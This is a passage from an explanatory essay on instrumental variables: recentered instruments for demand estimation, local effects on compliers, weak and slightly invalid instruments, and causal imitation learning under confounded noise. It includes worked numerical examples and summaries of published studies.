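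The usual solution is to use product characteristics as instruments, but firms choose those characteristics. *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (Borusyak, Caceres Bravo and Hull, 2025) gives the example of a model that sorts products into groups, such as small cars and vans. The number of products in a group is a common instrument for estimating how readily buyers switch within it. If firms launch more small cars where small cars are popular, that number is related to hidden demand and the instrument is invalid.

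Their alternative is to build instruments from cost shocks, such as exchange rate changes that affect imported cars. For the grouped model, a simple instrument is the product's cost shock minus the average shock in its group. This instrument depends on the grouping, which firms chose, but whether a product's shock is above or below its group's average is due to chance.

More complicated formulas need a correction called recentering, which subtracts the instrument's expected value. Suppose the instrument is the total of all rivals' cost shocks, and shocks average $100. The expected total is $400 for a product with four rivals and $100 for a product with one. The raw total therefore partly reflects the number of rivals, so it has the same problem as the number of products. If the four rivals' shocks total $460 and the single rival's shock is $70, the recentered instrument is +$60 for the first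 product and −$30 for the second. When the expected value is too complicated to calculate by hand, the analyst can reshuffle the shocks among comparable products many times, keeping the characteristics fixed, recalculate the instrument each time, and subtract the average.

In simulations where firms chose strategically which products to launch, instruments based on product characteristics gave clearly biased estimates, while recentered instruments stayed accurate. When characteristics were exogenous, recentered instruments were about as precise as the better characteristic-based ones. They became less precise when cost shocks varied less, and they can't be used in a market without such shocks.

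### Predicting price responses without exogenous characteristics

Those simulations assumed a particular formula for demand. Borusyak, Chen and colleagues prove that recentered instruments can also work without assuming one, as long as the analyst only wants to know what would happen if prices changed.

The key is to use characteristics as clues about demand. In the tea and coffee example, suppose shops in tea-loving towns stock more kinds of tea. The number of teas then helps reveal which towns love tea, even though it would be a bad instrument because shops choose it in response to local tastes. The absurd theory predicts that towns with many teas will switch to coffee after the price change. If these towns buy mostly tea at both sets of prices, the theory is wrong.

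In the general argument, δ is the underlying demand for each product. It combines the effects of the product's characteristics and of hidden tastes, but excludes the effect of its price. X is a characteristic of each product that affects sales only through δ, and Z is a set of cost shocks unrelated to δ among markets with the same X.

1. Any candidate theory of demand converts a market's prices and shares into an implied δ.
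2. Under the true theory, δ is unrelated to every recentered instrument. The analyst can therefore reject any candidate whose implied δ is correlated with one.
3. An assumption called faithfulness guarantees that, for every surviving candidate, the implied δ depends only on the true δ and not on prices. The candidate may use a different scale, as Fahrenheit does for temperature.
4. To predict the effect of new prices, the analyst converts the current shares into δ, holds it fixed, changes the prices and converts back. The choice of scale cancels out, so all the surviving candidates make the same prediction.

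Formally, faithfulness requires that, for any function H(δ,P), if the average of H among markets with the same X does not vary with Z, then H does not depend on P. Every effect of prices must therefore show up in some average that the analyst can observe. This requires cost shocks that move prices substantially and characteristics that are closely related to demand. If the number of teas were unrelated to a town's tastes, the analyst could not rule out the absurd theory.

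Borusyak, Chen and colleagues regard faithfulness as a technical condition much like completeness. They prove that it follows from completeness under several sets of extra assumptions, but they construct a case where completeness holds but faithfulness fails. Their result concerns what unlimited data could reveal, and they leave the theory of estimating such flexible models to later work. For now, the result's main practical use is to support recentered instruments in models with a fixed formula.

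The result is consistent with Berry and Haile's. Predicting the effects of changes in both prices and characteristics still takes 2J instruments, while predicting the effects of price changes alone takes J instruments and J good clues about demand. An analyst could therefore learn how towns would respond to a tax on tea without learning how they would respond if shops stocked more kinds of tea.

### Whose response an instrument measures

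The fish estimate of −1.08 relies on the assumption that buyers are equally sensitive to price every day and at every price. In *Non-Parametric Demand Analysis with an Application to the Demand for Fish*, Angrist, Graddy and Imbens drop that assumption and show that the instrument then gives a weighted average of responses that vary by day and price. They describe such estimates as "essentially local and context-specific".

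The weights depend on how much the instrument moves the price, which the analyst doesn't control. Suppose that a 1% higher price reduces the quantity buyers want by 0.5% on half of all days and by 2% on the other half, so the average elasticity is −1.25. Suppose also that sellers offer 1% more fish for every 1% increase in price. A storm that reduces the supply by a given amount will then raise the price twice as much on days when buyers are less sensitive, because it takes a larger increase to make them buy less. Those days get twice the weight, so the estimate is −1.0. The typical price at the Fulton market was about 75 cents a pound in calm weather and $1.04 after a storm, so the estimate is also weak evidence of what buyers would do at $3.

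When the circumstance is either present or absent, the instrument measures its effect on compliers, the people whose status the instrument changed. The flu letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered the hospitalization rate by 1.5 points. Dividing the second figure by the first, using unrounded figures, gives a reduction of 12.5 points among compliers, although the margin of error includes zero. Of all the patients, 18.9% would have been vaccinated with or without the letter, and 69.2% would have gone unvaccinated either way. The experiment can't show the vaccine's effect on either group. For the whole population, the data are compatible with anything from a 24-point reduction in hospitalizations to a 64-point increase.

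This interpretation requires that nobody does the opposite of what the instrument encourages. The compliers also can't be identified individually, because the data never show what a patient would have done if the physician's letter assignment had been reversed. The economist Angus Deaton has written that he finds it hard to make sense of such an effect. Imbens replies that if a medical trial included only men, researchers who wanted to know about everyone should still report the result and say that it applies to men. That is a fair defense of publishing the estimate, but anyone who applies it to people other than the compliers needs a further reason to think they are similar.

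### From responses to preferences

A fish dealer who wants to know how much a higher price would reduce sales needs only the response that the instrument measures, but other questions require more than that. Heckman and Urzua, in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, discuss a rule they call Marschak's Maxim, which is to choose a method that can answer a well-posed economic question with as few assumptions as possible.

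For example, if buyers paid all of a 10% tax on whiting, the estimate of −1.08 implies that sales would fall by about 10%. But sellers would probably accept a lower price to keep some of their customers. If they offer 1% more fish for every 1% increase in price, sales would fall by only about 5%. Economists can't use storms to estimate how sellers respond to prices, because storms change the supply itself.

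Working out what people want requires a model of how they choose. In the insurance example, a $10 increase in the price of the default plan made 1.4% of customers switch, but more than half of them switched only because the increase made them pay attention. If the insurer had set the increase by tossing a coin, the instrument would be perfect and the measured response would still be 1.4%. An analyst who assumed that everyone had been paying attention would overestimate how much customers care about price.

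The estimated price effect also sets the rate at which the model converts value into dollars. In the simple logit model of the car market, one unit of value was worth about $11,200 under ordinary regression and $4,600 with instruments. An analyst who ignored hidden quality would therefore overstate how much buyers would pay for a given gain in value.

But correcting the price effect doesn't correct the estimated values of a car's other features. In the logit model with instruments, having air conditioning as standard was worth 1.289 units, or about $6,000 in 1983 dollars, when the average car sold for $8,604. Berry and colleagues included air conditioning as a stand-in for luxury, and cars that had it probably had better seats and quieter engines too, so the $6,000 would be a poor guide to what someone would pay to add air conditioning to an otherwise identical car. An analyst who wants a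 reward function that covers comfort, size and speed needs outside variation in those as well as in price.

Economists can check whether measured responses are consistent with people choosing what they prefer. Bhattacharya (2018), in *Income Effects and Rationalizability in Multinomial Choice Models*, sets out conditions under which a random utility model could have produced a given set of choice probabilities. When the conditions hold, the analyst can recover a distribution of preferences and bound the welfare effect of a new tax. Bhattacharya also proves that, when everyone considers every option, the symmetry between price effects that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl rely on holds if and only if income does not influence choices. An analyst who finds unequal effects therefore has to decide whether income effects or inattention is the more plausible cause, and for a $10 change in a premium, inattention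 seems more plausible.

If the model of choice is wrong, valid instruments make only some of its conclusions reliable. In *Causal Interpretation of Structural IV Estimands*, Andrews, Barahona and colleagues study the modest guarantee that an analyst will find no effect when there is none. Even this generally requires the estimation method to meet a condition they call strong exclusion. The guarantee would cover a case where price has no effect on sales, but the size of any effect, and its value in dollars, would still depend on the model.

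## Instruments for learning from recorded demonstrations

When someone demonstrates a task, each action helps produce the next situation, so a hidden factor that lasts for more than one step can distort both the situation and the response to it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. A gust pushes the drone to the right and is still blowing as the pilot steers back. The recording shows the drone's actual movement, which combines the pilot's steering with the wind, so the pilot looks less eager to return to the line than they are.

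The simplest way to copy a demonstration is behavioral cloning, which predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. A clone of this pilot learns the wind's effects as if they were part of the pilot's skill.

### How the wind gets into the copy

Let s be the drone's distance to the right of the line, and a its sideways movement in the next step. Suppose the pilot always tries to correct half the distance, so that

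s_t = s_{t−1} + a_{t−1}

a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}.

Each gust u affects two movements in a row. The gusts are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

Over a long flight, s has a variance of 4, and its covariance with the wind in the next movement is 1. A regression of a on s therefore gives a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25. The clone corrects only a quarter of the distance, and more recordings would not change that. In the same kind of wind, its average squared distance from the line is 8, compared with 4 for the pilot.

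The clone has learned E[a | s], the average movement in the recordings when the drone is at s. A better target is E[a | do(s)], the average movement if someone placed the drone at s regardless of the wind. In the example, the first is −0.25s and the second is −0.5s. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction using a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. The days when a farmer ran the sprinkler differ from other days in season and rainfall, so they don't show how slippery the pavement would be if someone turned the sprinkler on regardless of the season.

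One way to learn E[a | do(s)] is to ask the pilot what they would do in each position, but the pilot may no longer be available when the recordings are old.

### Past positions as instruments

Swamy and colleagues use the drone's previous position as an instrument. The previous position helps predict the current one, and the gusts in the current movement came too late to affect the previous position. The pilot responds only to where the drone is now. In the example, the ratio of covariances is cov(a_t, s_{t−1}) / cov(s_t, s_{t−1}) = −1.5/3 = −0.5, which matches the pilot's true rule.

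Most tasks need a more complicated rule than a single slope. The general requirement for a rule π is

E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_{t−1}] = 0.

This is a conditional moment restriction, which requires the rule's errors to average zero for every previous position. Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms for finding such a rule.

DoubIL uses a simulator:

1. Clone the recording, including the effects of the wind.
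2. Starting from each recorded position, use the clone and the simulator to generate several possible next positions, with fresh gusts.
3. Find a rule whose average prediction across those simulated positions matches the action the recording shows next.

The recorded action still contains the real gust, but the simulated positions do not, so the wind no longer links the action to the positions. The last step averages the simulated positions because their random scatter would otherwise act like measurement error. In the drone example, fitting the rule to one simulated position at a time would give a slope of −0.28.

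ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains one network to represent a rule and a second to predict that rule's errors from the previous position alone. If the first network learns the clone's rule, the second will learn that the drone moves further left than predicted whenever it was on the right a step earlier. The true rule's only errors come from the wind, and the previous position can't predict them.

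Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft and controlling two running robots. They trained an expert for each task and added noise to its actions, some of it carried over from the previous step. Both algorithms recovered the expert's intended actions more accurately than cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert's performance on the two running tasks. The researchers generated the noise themselves, so the tests show that the algorithms work when their assumptions about the noise hold. The tests don't measure how often real pilots face such noise.

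The difference between the clone's action and the corrected action also estimates the average wind in each state. In the example, the difference is 0.25s, so when the drone is 2 units to the right, the wind pushes it right by 0.5 on average. If the instrument is valid, a large difference suggests that a hidden factor has distorted the data.

An imitation learner can also fail when it observes everything that influenced the expert, as Swamy and colleagues note. For example, a self-driving system that observes its own brake indicator may learn to brake only when the indicator is already on. Such a learner fails because its own mistakes take it into situations that were rare in the recordings, and an instrument does not fix that.

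### What the expert saw and the recording missed

The pilot in this example did not know about the gusts in advance, but experts often know something that is missing from the recording. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline staff who set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events. The final ticket price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin. The data include neither the seasons nor the costs.

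An imitator should remove the cost fluctuations, because they were never part of the staff's decision, but it should try to infer the season, because a good pricing decision depends on it. If it averaged out both, it would learn a policy that charges the same margin in August as in February.

Rust's model of Zurcher's bus engine replacements has a similar issue. It treats whatever only Zurcher knew, such as an odd engine noise, as independent from month to month. If a worn part made the same noise for several months, Zurcher would tend to replace noisy engines early, and the engines that reached high mileage would be unusually quiet. Rust's estimates would then partly mix the effect of mileage with that of noise.

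Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

a_t = π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t) + uᵋ_t,

where π_E is the expert's rule, uᵒ is what only the expert saw, and uᵋ is noise that nobody saw. Since the imitator can't see uᵒ, the best it can do is to infer it from the history h_t, which contains every earlier state and action and the current state. The target is therefore the expert's average intended action given that history, π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t) | h_t].

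Cloning the expert with the full history as input would not find this target, because the history also helps predict the noise. But suppose the noise at any moment is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier. Averaging over everything that could follow the older history h_{t−k} then removes the noise, which leaves

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

This is the same kind of condition as before, with the older history as the instrument. Shao and colleagues' algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the k steps that could follow each older history, then trains a policy on the generated histories. One version fits the two parts on different portions of the data, which limits how much errors in the first part affect the second.

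They prove that the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T²(c · ε · ν + 2δ).

T is the number of steps in the task, and ε measures how far the learned policy is from satisfying the condition. The factor ν rises as the instrument gets weaker, and c depends on the distribution of the noise. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ.

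The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting performance. In a task with 500 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible shortfall is 1,000, and the bound exceeds that when δ is above 0.002.

In a simulation of ticket pricing, Shao and colleagues gave each method 40 recordings of 500 steps. Cloning did little better than random pricing, even when it used the history. A version of ResiduIL that removed the cost fluctuations but ignored the season did better than cloning but worse than DML-IL. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. At 20 steps, it did about as well as ResiduIL, because data that old contained little information about the current season.

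DML-IL also did best in three simulated robot tasks, where the expert knew a changing target speed that was missing from the data. But Shao and colleagues rescaled the robots' recorded positions according to the target speed so that the speed could be inferred from the history. Real experts' private information may be harder to infer.

### How long the noise lasts

All these methods depend on how long the hidden noise persists. The basic versions of DoubIL and ResiduIL assume that each gust affects two actions in a row. If each gust in the drone example affected three, the previous position would already reflect some of the wind in the current movement, so it would no longer be a valid instrument. The table shows each method's estimate, in this case, of the share of the distance that the pilot tries to correct. The true share is 50%.

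| Each gust affects | Cloning | Position one step back | Position two steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two movements | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Three movements | 16% | 34% | 50% |

Going further back than necessary keeps the instrument valid but makes it weaker. With two-movement gusts, the instrument's correlation with the current position falls from 0.75 to 0.38 when the analyst goes back two steps instead of one.

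DML-IL requires the user to supply k, the number of steps the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues tested it with values of k below 10 when the noise lasted 10 steps. A score of 1 matches an expert without noise, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Value of k entered | Running robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
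| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot's performance held up under a moderate error and then dropped suddenly, while performance on ticket pricing declined steadily. A user could not tell in advance which pattern to expect. Shao and colleagues say that data generally can't confirm the value of k, so users have to rely on what they know about the task. For example, an airline may know how long its operating costs take to appear in its accounts.

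Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the right lag from the data. They first show that DoubIL and ResiduIL perform much worse when the noise spans three actions instead of two. Their own model, C2L, allows noise to last for any fixed number of steps. It tests past states one at a time, beginning with the most recent:

1. Treat the past state as an instrument and find the rule it implies.
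2. Calculate the errors that this rule leaves in the recorded actions.
3. Test whether the errors are statistically independent of the past state. If they are, accept it as the instrument. Otherwise, go back another step.

If an instrument is valid, the errors are only noise that arose after it, so they are independent of it. But the first step chooses the rule that makes the errors uncorrelated with the candidate instrument. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, uncorrelated variables are also independent, so every candidate passes the test. In the drone example with three-movement gusts, the test would accept the position one step back as an instrument, and the estimate would be that the pilot corrects 34% of the distance.

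Zeng and colleagues prove this limitation. They also prove that the test can work in linear models when some of the noise isn't normally distributed. For nonlinear models, they assume that any wrong rule leaves a detectable link between its errors and the candidate, which is close to assuming that the test works.

In simulations, the test chose the right past state more than 80% of the time once it had enough recordings, and the resulting policies were closer to the expert's than those from DoubIL and ResiduIL. In the default simulations, the noise lasted longer than those two algorithms assume, so the comparison mainly shows how much the wrong lag hurts performance. The test accepts the first candidate it can't reject, so it is likely to choose too recent a state when data are scarce. C2L may do worse if the persistence of the noise changes during a task.

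If a hidden factor lasts for the whole recording, it affects every past state, so none of them is a valid instrument. A driver who is tired for an entire trip may look just like one who prefers to drive the way tired people do. DoubIL, ResiduIL and DML-IL also assume that the noise adds to the expert's intended action, as a gust adds to a drone's movement. Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare.

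### From a policy to a reward

Even when these methods work, they recover only what the expert would do in each state. To infer a reward from that, the analyst still needs an anchor action or some other restriction.

Removing the noise can even discard useful information. The performance guarantees for DoubIL, ResiduIL and DML-IL assume that the expert always intends the same action in the same circumstances. All remaining randomness then counts as noise, so there are no choice frequencies for the logit formula to turn into value gaps.

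Correcting the policy is still worthwhile, because errors in it can lead to much larger errors in the reward. Suppose an analyst assumes that the pilot dislikes two things, the squared distance from the line and the squared amount of steering, and cares equally about every future step. Let q and r be the weights on distance and steering. The best rule is to correct a share K of the distance at each step, where

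q/r = K²/(1 − K).

The pilot's true rule, K = 0.5, implies q/r = 0.5, while the clone's rule, K = 0.25, implies q/r = 0.083. An analyst who used the clone would therefore conclude that the pilot cares one-sixth as much about staying on course as they do. A drone designed to serve that preference would save effort but drift further off course than the pilot wants.

The implied q/r also depends on the pilot's patience. If the pilot gives each step half the weight of the one before, correcting half the distance implies q/r = 1.5, three times as high. We can't determine which value is right by using an instrument for the wind.

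### The missing tail light

Inverse reinforcement learning can also fail because a hidden factor misleads the analyst about what each action causes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with drone footage of highway drivers. The car in front brakes half the time, and the driver behind reacts to its tail light, which the footage doesn't show.

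| Front car | What the driver does | Distance if the driver accelerates | Distance if the driver holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Holds back | Bad | Good |
| Not braking | Accelerates | Good | Bad |

The reward is α for a good distance and zero for a bad one. The driver always keeps a good distance and earns α. A clone learns only that the driver accelerates half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns 0.5α on average.

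Suppose an analyst uses inverse reinforcement learning and correctly assumes that α is positive. To choose a policy, the analyst has to predict what happens when a car accelerates or holds back. In the footage, a good distance always follows both actions, because the driver could see the tail light when choosing. Every policy therefore looks perfect. Even though the analyst is right about what the driver values, they might choose to accelerate all the time, which also earns 0.5α.

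Without the hidden factor, the same approach can improve on the expert. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a simpler case where accelerating always leads to a good distance, but the driver mistakenly fails to accelerate 10% of the time. The driver and the clone both earn 0.9α. An analyst who knows that α is positive will accelerate every time and earn α.

### Repairs that use a causal graph

Bareinboim and colleagues use causal graphs to work out when imitation is possible. A causal graph has an arrow from each factor to everything it directly affects. In the driving example, the tail light represents the front car's braking, which affects both the driver's action and the distance. The braking creates a "backdoor" connection between action and distance that is separate from the action's own effect.

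Cloning can match the expert's average reward if every action meets at least one of two conditions:

- The information the imitator uses for that action blocks all the backdoor connections between the action and the outcome. Recording the tail light would achieve this, because the clone could then learn to hold back when the light is on.
- The action no longer affects the outcome once the imitator makes its own later decisions. For example, an early lane change might matter only because the driver brakes differently afterwards. If the imitator's braking ignores the lane, copying the lane change badly does no harm.

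If these conditions can't be met even when the imitator can use everything recorded before each action, then every clone does worse than the expert in at least one situation consistent with the graph. In the driving example, the remedy is to record the tail light or something else that reveals the braking. The history won't help if the front car brakes at random, because earlier footage then gives no information about whether the car is braking now.

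Using more information can make imitation worse. Taking a recorded variable into account creates a misleading connection between action and outcome if one hidden factor affects both the variable and the action, and another affects both the variable and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random models for each of four graphs. In one graph, the imitator averaged an error of 0.13% when it used every recorded variable and 0.04% when it used the inputs chosen from the graph. The largest average error for any method was 0.27%, so the driving example, where the imitator loses half the reward, is an extreme case.

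Inverse reinforcement learning needs a stricter condition, because the analyst has to predict the results of policies that the expert never followed. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is possible if the imitator meets the conditions for cloning and drops every input it doesn't need. The analyst can then calculate how often each outcome would occur under any policy that uses only the remaining inputs. Finally, the analyst chooses the policy that does best, relative to the expert, under the least favorable reward function among those considered possible.

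In a simulation with two actions and hidden factors, ordinary cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both did worse than the expert. Cloning with inputs chosen from the graph matched the expert. The corrected version of inverse reinforcement learning did better than the expert because the researchers also specified that two features of the outcome increase the reward. They generated the data from the same graph they gave to the algorithms, but someone working with real footage would have to know that drivers respond to a light the footage doesn't show.

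The corrected method still does not identify the expert's reward function. It uses the least favorable reward function to choose a safe policy, but this function is not an estimate of what the expert wants. In the driving example, changing α from 1 to 10 would not change the footage, so the footage can't be used to infer how much the driver would give up to keep a good distance.

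## What goes wrong with weak or invalid instruments

An instrument can be valid and still be almost useless because it barely moves the circumstance of interest. Take the earlier example of prices, where the value to buyers is u = −P + 2ξ, and let the cost of materials matter less:

P = πZ + ξ.

Setting π = 1 gives the original example. With π = 0.1, materials explain only 1% of the variation in prices. An ordinary regression of value on price then gives a slope of +0.98, as if buyers preferred higher prices, even though the true effect is still −1.

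### Dividing by a small number

The instrumental variables estimate is cov(u,Z)/cov(P,Z). The true value of the denominator, the covariance between price and materials, is now 0.1. In a sample of 100 products, materials and hidden quality will be slightly related by chance, which typically moves the denominator by about 0.1 in either direction. If half the products have expensive materials, the estimate is 1 − 0.2/D, where D is the denominator in the sample.

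The table shows four samples the analyst might draw. The first-stage F statistic measures how strongly the instruments predict the price. With one instrument, it is the squared ratio of the instrument's estimated effect on the price to that effect's standard error.

| D | F | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | −3.00 | 8.0 | −18.7 to 12.7 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 2.0 | −4.9 to 2.9 |
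| 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.98 to 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 9.4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.09 to 0.76 |

When D is even closer to zero, the estimates become absurd, at −19 when D is 0.01 and +21 when D is −0.01. An analyst would probably notice those, so the errors in the bottom two rows are more dangerous. When expensive materials happen to coincide with good hidden quality, the instrument looks stronger, the estimate moves toward the regression estimate, and the standard error shrinks. Both of those intervals exclude the true value of −1. Over many samples of 100 products, the interval would miss the true value about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

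Keane and Neal (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, found that this link between estimates and standard errors persists until F is in the thousands. It makes the usual test more likely to detect effects in the direction of the regression's bias than effects in the other direction. This is a problem when estimating demand, where hidden quality biases the estimate upward and the true effect of price is negative.

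Resampling the data, a common way to get confidence intervals for machine-learning estimates, doesn't solve the problem. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, explain that the estimated effect of an instrument is never exactly zero, even when the true effect is. The instrument is therefore always relevant in the resampled data.

### Many weak instruments

An analyst with a weak instrument might look for more like it. Adding them makes the estimate more stable, but it can stabilize near the wrong value.

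With more instruments, the first-stage prediction of the price also fits more chance variation, which in this example is hidden quality. Suppose that for every unit of variation it picks up by chance, it picks up λ units that the instruments really caused. Hidden quality then accounts for 1/(λ + 1) of the variation in the predicted price, so

bias of the two-stage estimate ≈ bias of the regression / (λ + 1).

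In the example, the regression estimate is too high by about 2. With many instruments and λ = 4, the two-stage estimate would average about −0.6.

Here λ is the population version of F. The sample F averages about λ + 1, so the share of the bias that remains is roughly one divided by the reported F. This approximation assumes many valid instruments that explain little of the price. In *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995) calculated the exact share for normally distributed errors. When λ is 4, the share is 20% with 100 instruments, 17% with 10 and 9% with three. With a single instrument, the average bias is undefined because a denominator near zero can produce estimates of any size.

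Bound and colleagues also showed that a useless instrument can look convincing. In 1991, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger had used people's season of birth to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. American children born early in the year start school at an older age, so they can legally leave with less schooling. One version of the analysis, on a sample of 329,509 men, combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth to make 178 instruments. It implied that a year of schooling raises weekly earnings by about 8.1%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

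At Krueger's suggestion, Bound and colleagues replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones and repeated the analysis 500 times. The average estimate was 6.0%, close to the 6.3% from an ordinary regression, and the average standard error was 1.5 points. Random quarters of birth can't remove any bias, yet a typical run gave an effect four standard errors above zero. Only the F statistics, which were always close to 1, showed the problem. With the real quarters of birth, F was 1.9, so those estimates probably kept about half of the regression's bias despite the very large sample.

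### How large F should be

The usual advice is that F should exceed 10. According to Andrews and colleagues, the rule comes from Douglas Staiger and James Stock, whose *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments* (1994) showed that two-stage estimates can be badly biased even in large samples. The rule works reasonably well for limiting bias when there are several instruments. Stock and Motohiro Yogo later calculated that, for 3 to 30 instruments, the cutoff is between 9 and 11.5 if the worst bias is to stay below 10% of the regression's.

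Researchers also came to use the rule as a reason to trust confidence intervals based on one instrument. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) shows that when analysts require F to exceed 10, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time can reject it up to 11.3% of the time. To bring the rate down to 5%, they must either require F to exceed 104.7 or keep the cutoff of 10 and extend the interval to 3.43 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Under either rule, if F is below the cutoff, the data don't rule out any value.

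Lee and colleagues therefore proposed an adjustment called tF, which widens the confidence interval more when F is lower. The interval extends 4.92 standard errors on each side of the estimate when F is 6.25, and 2.16 when F is 49. They applied it to 61 papers from the *American Economic Review*. In the version published in 2022, standard errors grew by at least 49% for a quarter of the estimates. About one in four of the results that had passed the usual tests was no longer statistically significant.

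Discarding every analysis with a low F makes the remaining results more misleading. In the example with 100 products, about one sample in fifty would reach an F of 10, and only because materials happened to be related to hidden quality. All of those samples would give a price effect above +0.35. In simulations based on published papers, Andrews and colleagues found that dropping cases with F below 10 raised the worst rate of false rejections from under 35% to over 70%.

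Angrist and Kolesár (2023) argue in *One instrument to rule them all* that the concern about single instruments is exaggerated. The worst distortions occur when the unrecorded influences on the outcome are almost perfectly correlated with those on the circumstance. If that correlation is below 0.76, the usual 95% interval misses the true value at most 10% of the time, however weak the instrument. In three well-known studies, of schooling, family size and class size, they estimated that the correlation was never above 0.47. They also found that discarding estimates whose first stage has the wrong sign roughly halves the typical bias and does almost no harm to the intervals.

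The correlation in the price example is 1 because only materials and hidden quality affect the price. Real prices change for other reasons too, so 19% is pessimistic. But none of the three studies involves sellers who can see the hidden quality and charge for it, so I would worry more about demand estimates than Angrist and Kolesár do about labor economics.

An interval that usually contains the truth can still be too wide to be useful. In a later version of their guide, Keane and Neal (2024) show that when F is between 10 and 20, an ordinary regression estimate has a high probability of being closer to the truth than the instrumental variables estimate.

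### The Anderson-Rubin test

Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published a test in 1949 that avoids dividing by the small covariance. It checks one candidate for the price effect at a time:

1. Pick a candidate value b.
2. Subtract b · P from the value to buyers. If b is the true effect, only hidden quality is left.
3. Test whether what is left is related to the instrument. If it clearly is, reject b.
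4. Repeat for other values of b, and report all those that survive.

If the instrument is valid, the Anderson-Rubin interval contains the true effect 95% of the time in large samples, however weak the instrument is. In the sample where D was 0.20, the usual interval ran from −0.98 to 0.98 and just missed the true effect. The Anderson-Rubin interval ran from −39 to 0.49. It is much wider, but it fairly reflects what can be learned from 100 products and a weak instrument.

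In the sample where D was 0.10, the test rejects only values between 0.32 and 3.08, so the interval includes everything outside that range and is unbounded in both directions. When b is enormous, b · P is much larger than everything else in the second step, and the test effectively becomes a test of whether the price is related to materials. If the data can't establish that relationship, they can't rule out an enormous effect. With one instrument, the interval is unbounded whenever F is below 3.84, the square of 1.96.

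Andrews and colleagues explain that any method valid with arbitrarily weak instruments must sometimes give an unbounded confidence interval. An irrelevant instrument provides no information about the effect, so an interval that was always finite would miss the true effect too often.

This protection adds little to the length of the interval when the instrument is strong. Andrews and colleagues compared Anderson-Rubin intervals with the usual ones for 34 published estimates that each used one instrument. Two of the Anderson-Rubin intervals were unbounded. The others were on average 56.5% longer than the usual ones, but only 20.3% longer when F was above 10 and 0.04% longer when F was above 50.

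It is less clear whether the Anderson-Rubin test or the tF scale gives shorter intervals. Lee and colleagues proved that tF intervals are shorter on average when both are bounded. Li (2025) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* that Anderson-Rubin intervals were typically shorter in data from published papers. Both results can hold because a few samples with F barely above 3.84 produce huge intervals, like the one that reached −39, and these dominate the average.

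With several instruments, the Anderson-Rubin test can reject every value of the price effect, which means no single value fits all the instruments. More powerful tests exist for use with several instruments, but Andrews and colleagues found no consensus on which is best when the amount of noise varies across observations or the observations are related.

### Slightly invalid instruments

The Anderson-Rubin test protects against weak instruments but not against invalid ones. Suppose better products use slightly more expensive materials, so that Z has a correlation of 0.05 with hidden quality. With unlimited data, the estimate becomes

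−1 + 2 · cov(ξ,Z) / cov(P,Z) = −1 + 0.1 / (π + 0.05).

The error has the same numerator whether the instrument is strong or weak, but its denominator is smaller when the instrument is weak. The table also shows what happens if better products use slightly cheaper materials.

| Correlation of materials with hidden quality | Estimate when π = 1 | Estimate when π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.33 |
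| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.05 | −1.11 | −3.00 |

In the bottom right cell, the estimate with the instrument is off by 2, which is as bad as using no instrument. Bound and colleagues show that, in general, an instrument does better than an ordinary regression only if its correlation with the hidden factor is smaller than the price's correlation with the hidden factor multiplied by the price's correlation with the instrument. When the instrument explains 1% of the variation in price, its correlation with the price is only 0.1, so its correlation with the hidden factor must be less than a tenth of the price's. Almost nobody could argue from background knowledge that a correlation is 0.01 and not 0.1.

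Quarter of birth may have had this problem too. Men born in the first three months of the year had about 0.1 fewer years of schooling than other men and earned about 1.1% less. If schooling explained the whole earnings gap, a full year would be worth about 11%. But Bound and colleagues found that babies born in those months came from families with incomes about 2.4% lower. Given how closely sons' incomes follow their fathers', this alone could reduce the sons' earnings by about 0.95%, nearly the whole gap. The family income data were for children born in the late 1970s, so the comparison is only suggestive for men born in the 1930s, but it shows that even a small violation can matter.

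A larger sample does not help with this error. It raises F and narrows the interval around −0.33.

### Instruments built from rival products

In the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model of demand, the characteristics of rival products serve as instruments because competition affects markups. This effect can become very weak in a large market.

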